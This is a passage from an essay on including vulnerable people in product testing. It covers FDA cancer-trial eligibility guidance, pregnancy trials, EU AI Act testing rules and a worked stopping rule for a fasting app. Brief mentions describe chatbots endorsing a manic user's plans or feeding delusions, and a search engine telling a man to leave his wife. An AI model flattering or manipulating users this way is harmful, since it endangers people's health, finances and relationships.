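Stepwise inclusion means admitting more vulnerable people as evidence accumulates. The FDA's *Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Criteria* (2026) recommends this approach for limits on laboratory results. The first human trials of a wholly new type of drug should generally keep the conventional limits as a precaution, and in later trials companies should drop any limit that the evidence no longer supports.

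Companies often fail to take the later steps. The FDA cites an analysis of cancer trials in which eligibility limits hardly varied, which suggests that companies copy them from early trials into late ones. Some limits make little sense for any trial. Low potassium adds to the danger of a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, so investigators commonly require a potassium level "within normal limits". That rule also excludes patients whose potassium is slightly high, although they face no extra risk of this kind. Another common limit is a minimum count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Many African Americans have an inherited trait that lowers this count without making infections more likely, so a standard cut-off can exclude them for no medical reason.

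Stepwise inclusion protects vulnerable people only if access to the product widens in the same steps as the testing. If the fasting company tests healthy people and then opens the app to everyone, its insulin users get no protection. The same thing happened when doctors gave spironolactone to patients whose kidney function was too poor for them to have qualified for the trial.

### Excluding vulnerable people or studying them

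Some argue for excluding people who can't easily refuse, or who would be hurt especially badly, because a researcher should not risk harming them in order to help others. Others would include them, since they will be exposed sooner or later and are safer when somebody is watching.

Pregnancy is the hardest case because the fetus can't consent and an injury may last for life. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, describes one school of thought that considers trials in pregnancy too risky. Many bioethicists and researchers reply that exclusion is also dangerous. Pregnant women still fall ill, and most treatment during pregnancy rests on expert opinion. *Update on ICH Guidelines E21 & E22* notes that researchers often withdraw women who become pregnant during a trial, and so lose the evidence those pregnancies could have provided.

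Suppose a new asthma drug causes a distinctive injury in 1 in 100 pregnancies. A trial in 300 pregnant women would injure about three babies and would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If doctors instead prescribed the untested drug to 30,000 pregnant women in the first year, about 300 babies would be injured. The argument for the trial is strong if those prescriptions are likely, but weak if an older, well-studied drug works just as well, because doctors could then avoid the new one.

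Researchers can also estimate a baby's exposure to a drug before any baby drinks breast milk containing it. According to The FDA Group, a consulting firm, a draft international guideline tells companies to measure how much of the drug passes into breast milk and then estimate the dose a baby would swallow.

Supporters of excluding children from trials can point out that a parent consents for the child and may judge the risk badly. Opponents reply that sick children need medicines and already receive many that no regulator has approved for their age. Giving a child an untested dose on a busy ward is hardly safer than giving one under careful supervision in a trial.

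This reply works less well for a companion chatbot, because no 12-year-old needs one the way a child with leukaemia needs treatment. A company that can keep children off its service has no good reason to test it on them. But if thousands of children will get in by lying about their age, the company needs to know what happens to them. It could start with older teenagers who already use such chatbots, get consent from both them and their parents, and have a psychologist monitor them.

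Serious mental illness may leave someone unable to consent. A man in a manic episode may agree to anything, and a chatbot that endorses his plans could cost him his savings. But most people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia are not constantly in crisis. They can decide whether to join while they are well, and can name a relative who may withdraw them if they become ill. Excluding everyone with a diagnosis treats them all as unable to consent, and many of them already use chatbots.

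It would be wrong to assign such people to a chatbot that researchers believe is harmful. It would be more defensible to recruit people who already use the current version, give half of them the new one, and have a clinician check on both groups every week. This could underestimate the harm, because the clinician would step in before a delusion took hold. The researchers would therefore need to count both hospital admissions and early signs, such as lost sleep or a participant's growing belief that the chatbot has a special message for them.

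In all three cases, excluding people from the test protects them if they will also be excluded from the release. Otherwise, it moves the risk from a few supervised volunteers to a much larger number of unsupervised people. Inclusion still needs limits, because people's eventual use of a product doesn't justify exposing volunteers to a danger that researchers could have found in the laboratory.

### Rules on who takes part in drug trials

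In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring drug and device companies to submit diversity action plans for certain trials, with goals for enrolling under-represented groups. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the requirement starts 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024 but has still not published the final version. DiAngelo (2025), in *Status check*, reports that the agency removed the draft from its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes.

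A court order later restored the page. In August 2026 the FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) still carried the words "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and a notice that the administration rejects some of the site's contents. DecenTrialz, a clinical trials company, reports that members of the House of Representatives writing the FDA's next budget have directed the agency to keep implementing the requirement. For now, companies have no enforceable duty to submit a plan.

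The FDA has made more progress on broadening eligibility criteria, without using targets. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*, reports that on 27 July 2026 the agency finalized guidances on laboratory results, patients' ability to carry out daily activities, and the waiting period between an old treatment and a new one. Fewer than 5% of cancer patients in treatment are in a trial, though more than 70% say they would be willing to join one.

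Investigators often exclude frail patients because side effects may harm them more, as AACR's *Broadening Clinical Trial Eligibility* explains. Companies also have a commercial reason, since sicker participants have more medical problems and can make a drug look dangerous. The FDA answers that a randomised trial separates the drug's effects from those of the illness, because both groups include similar patients. It also recommends planning separate cohorts of frailer patients from the start, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Three Guidances to Broaden Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (2026). An earlier draft went further to reassure companies by letting them leave these patients out of the main analysis, as Citeline's *Cancer Trials* reports. That is a reasonable compromise if somebody then studies the frail patients' results carefully. But all three FDA guidances are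 recommendations, which companies can ignore.

The guideline on pregnancy and breastfeeding, known as E21, is also unfinished. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators around the world agree on common standards. The draft, ICH's *Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* (2025), was endorsed on 14 May 2025 and then went out for public consultation. The final version is expected no earlier than the start of 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

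### The EU's rules for testing and monitoring AI

The EU AI Act has rules for testing "high-risk" AI systems on people before they go on sale. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, policing and medical devices. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* sets these conditions, among others:

- The company must write a test plan that describes the place, the people, the duration and the monitoring. A regulator must approve it, though in most cases 30 days of silence counts as approval.
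- The test can last six months, and the company can extend it once by another six.
- Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. There is an exception for some policing systems.
- The company must appropriately protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

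These conditions protect participants well but do much less to ensure that the test will predict harm to anyone else. The plan must describe the participants, but Article 60 doesn't require them to resemble the exposed population. Because participants must consent, a test of a hiring system will leave out applicants who distrust it. The one-year limit also means the test will miss harms that take longer to appear.

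The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, allows such tests for more products, including medical devices. It also delays the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

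The Act requires companies to actively monitor high-risk systems after release and to report serious incidents, according to the website Agent Liability EU. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act, and the monitoring duty is in a different one. But the delayed chapter contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. An ordinary companion chatbot would usually fall outside the high-risk categories.

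### A rule for deciding when to release

None of these measures yet obliges a company to enrol enough people from each group at risk to measure harm to that group. The fasting company could write a stricter rule for itself before the test begins:

1. Name the subgroups and settings in which the app might do unusual harm, including harm to bystanders.
2. For each one, require a minimum number of testers or another source of evidence.
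3. Choose the harms to count, who will count them and for how long.
4. Set a number of cases at which the release stops for that subgroup.
5. Keep the risky features away from any group for which the evidence is missing.

The table shows how this might look, with invented figures.

| Group or setting | Evidence required | Harm counted | Stop if | Access until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin users | 3,000 testers for a month | Hospital treatment for fainting | 7 cases | No fasting plans |
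| People with a past eating disorder | 500 testers, recruited through clinics | Relapse | 10 more cases than in a comparison group | No fasting plans |
| Outdoor workers in summer | 500 testers in July | Dizzy spells at work | 10 more cases than in a comparison group | Warning on hot days |
| Pregnant women | Existing medical research, with no test planned | None, since nobody is exposed | Not applicable | No fasting plans |
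| Everyone else | 7,000 testers for two weeks | Fainting, crashes and complaints | 10% worse than the old version | Staged release |

The minimum number of insulin users depends on the highest risk the company would accept for them. If it would accept 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 insulin users without a single injury, by the rule of three. The calculation is harder when people also faint for other reasons. If 1 insulin user in 1,000 would faint that month anyway, about three of the 3,000 would faint even if the app were harmless. A company that stopped at three cases would then have a 58% chance of a false alarm. Stopping at seven cuts that chance to 3% and gives a 79% chance of catching an app that causes 1 in 500 to faint. With 6,000 insulin users and a threshold of 12, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2% and the chance of catching the harm rises to nearly 95%.

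A threshold should apply to each subgroup separately. If insulin users reach seven cases, the company can stop their access and continue with everyone else. Some events, such as a death that probably resulted from the app's advice, should halt a subgroup's access immediately, whatever the count.

The company should set these numbers before anyone sees a result. Once a launch date is close, managers can find a reason to dismiss almost any bad result. OpenAI, for example, gave users' approval of GPT-4o more weight than its expert testers' unease.

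### Where the rule falls short

The rule covers only traits that somebody has named. If a common blood pressure tablet also makes fasting dangerous, the company won't have set a minimum for people who take it. Choosing the 7,000 other testers at random gives some protection, since people with the unnamed trait will be among them. It also helps to let testers describe problems in their own words and to have one person read every answer, because testers may report harms that nobody thought to list. For example, a list written in 2022 was unlikely to include a search engine telling a married man to leave his wife.

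To check a subgroup, a company also has to know who belongs to it, and many people would rather not tell a fasting app about their insulin use, let alone a past eating disorder. The European Union's amended AI Act now lets a wider range of AI companies use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The Act doesn't oblige anyone to answer truthfully. A clinic could instead recruit the testers, keep their names and send the company only the totals.

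Some groups are too small for any minimum to be practical. If only 1,000 of the 100 million users are pregnant, take insulin and have kidney disease, the company can't recruit 3,000 of them. If it recruited 30 and none came to harm, the group's risk could still be almost 10%. For such a group, the company has to rely on medical knowledge and restrict access.

The more subgroups a company watches, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it watches 20 groups, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, a harmless app has almost a 50% chance of setting off at least one. Raising every threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real harm. A better response to a borderline alarm is to pause access for that group, enrol more of its members and see whether the excess persists. A short pause has little downside.

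Restrictions also have drawbacks. An insulin user who wants the fasting plans can answer "no" to the question about insulin. The restriction then won't protect them, and the company's figures won't show that they use insulin. Others will lose a product that might have helped them. A restriction can also become permanent, because a company that already has 99 million customers may see little profit in studying the last million. Any restriction should therefore come with a date by which the company must run the missing study or explain publicly why it hasn't.

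### Monitoring after release

General release is the first stage that includes every kind of user and every bystander, so some harms will appear only then. Releasing gradually is still worthwhile. If the fasting company had missed the danger and opened the app to a random million people first, about 20 insulin users would have needed hospital treatment, compared with 2,000 after a full release.

Even when a release includes everyone, some harms may go unreported. Most monitoring depends on reports, so a person has to notice a harm, connect it with the product and take the trouble to write. Someone who has died can't do this, and a small child or a person in the middle of a psychotic episode is unlikely to. A user who speaks little English may not find the reporting form. People who are ashamed of what they told a chatbot may prefer to say nothing, and people who felt worse and deleted the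 app have no reason to come back. A pedestrian nearly hit by a driverless car may not know which company to contact.

Uneven reporting can hide a pattern. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 faints each month for other reasons, and users report 1% of all fainting fits to the company. After full release, about 3,000 insulin users faint, including the 2,000 whom the app harms, and they send 30 reports. Around 99,000 other users faint and send 990 reports. Insulin users are 1% of all users but send 3% of the reports, which should make an analyst suspicious. Now suppose insulin users tend to blame their medication and report only a third as often as everyone else. They send ten reports, or 1% of the total, which matches their share of users, so the analyst sees nothing unusual.

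The company can avoid this by looking for harm instead of waiting to hear about it. It could phone a random sample of users every month, including people who have deleted the app, and call extra insulin users for the same reason it enrolled extra ones in the test. Of 3,000 insulin users, about nine would report fainting, three times as many as expected. Health services can look for harm without contacting patients by linking prescriptions to hospital records. Researchers in Ontario did this for spironolactone, but only several years after prescriptions had jumped.

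Bystanders need a way to report problems without an account. Someone can also look directly for danger to bystanders, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras.

Monitoring also comes too late for anyone who has suffered a permanent harm, such as an injury before birth or the exposure of their contacts by Google Buzz. The harder a harm is to undo, the more of the evidence a company needs to gather before release rather than through monitoring.
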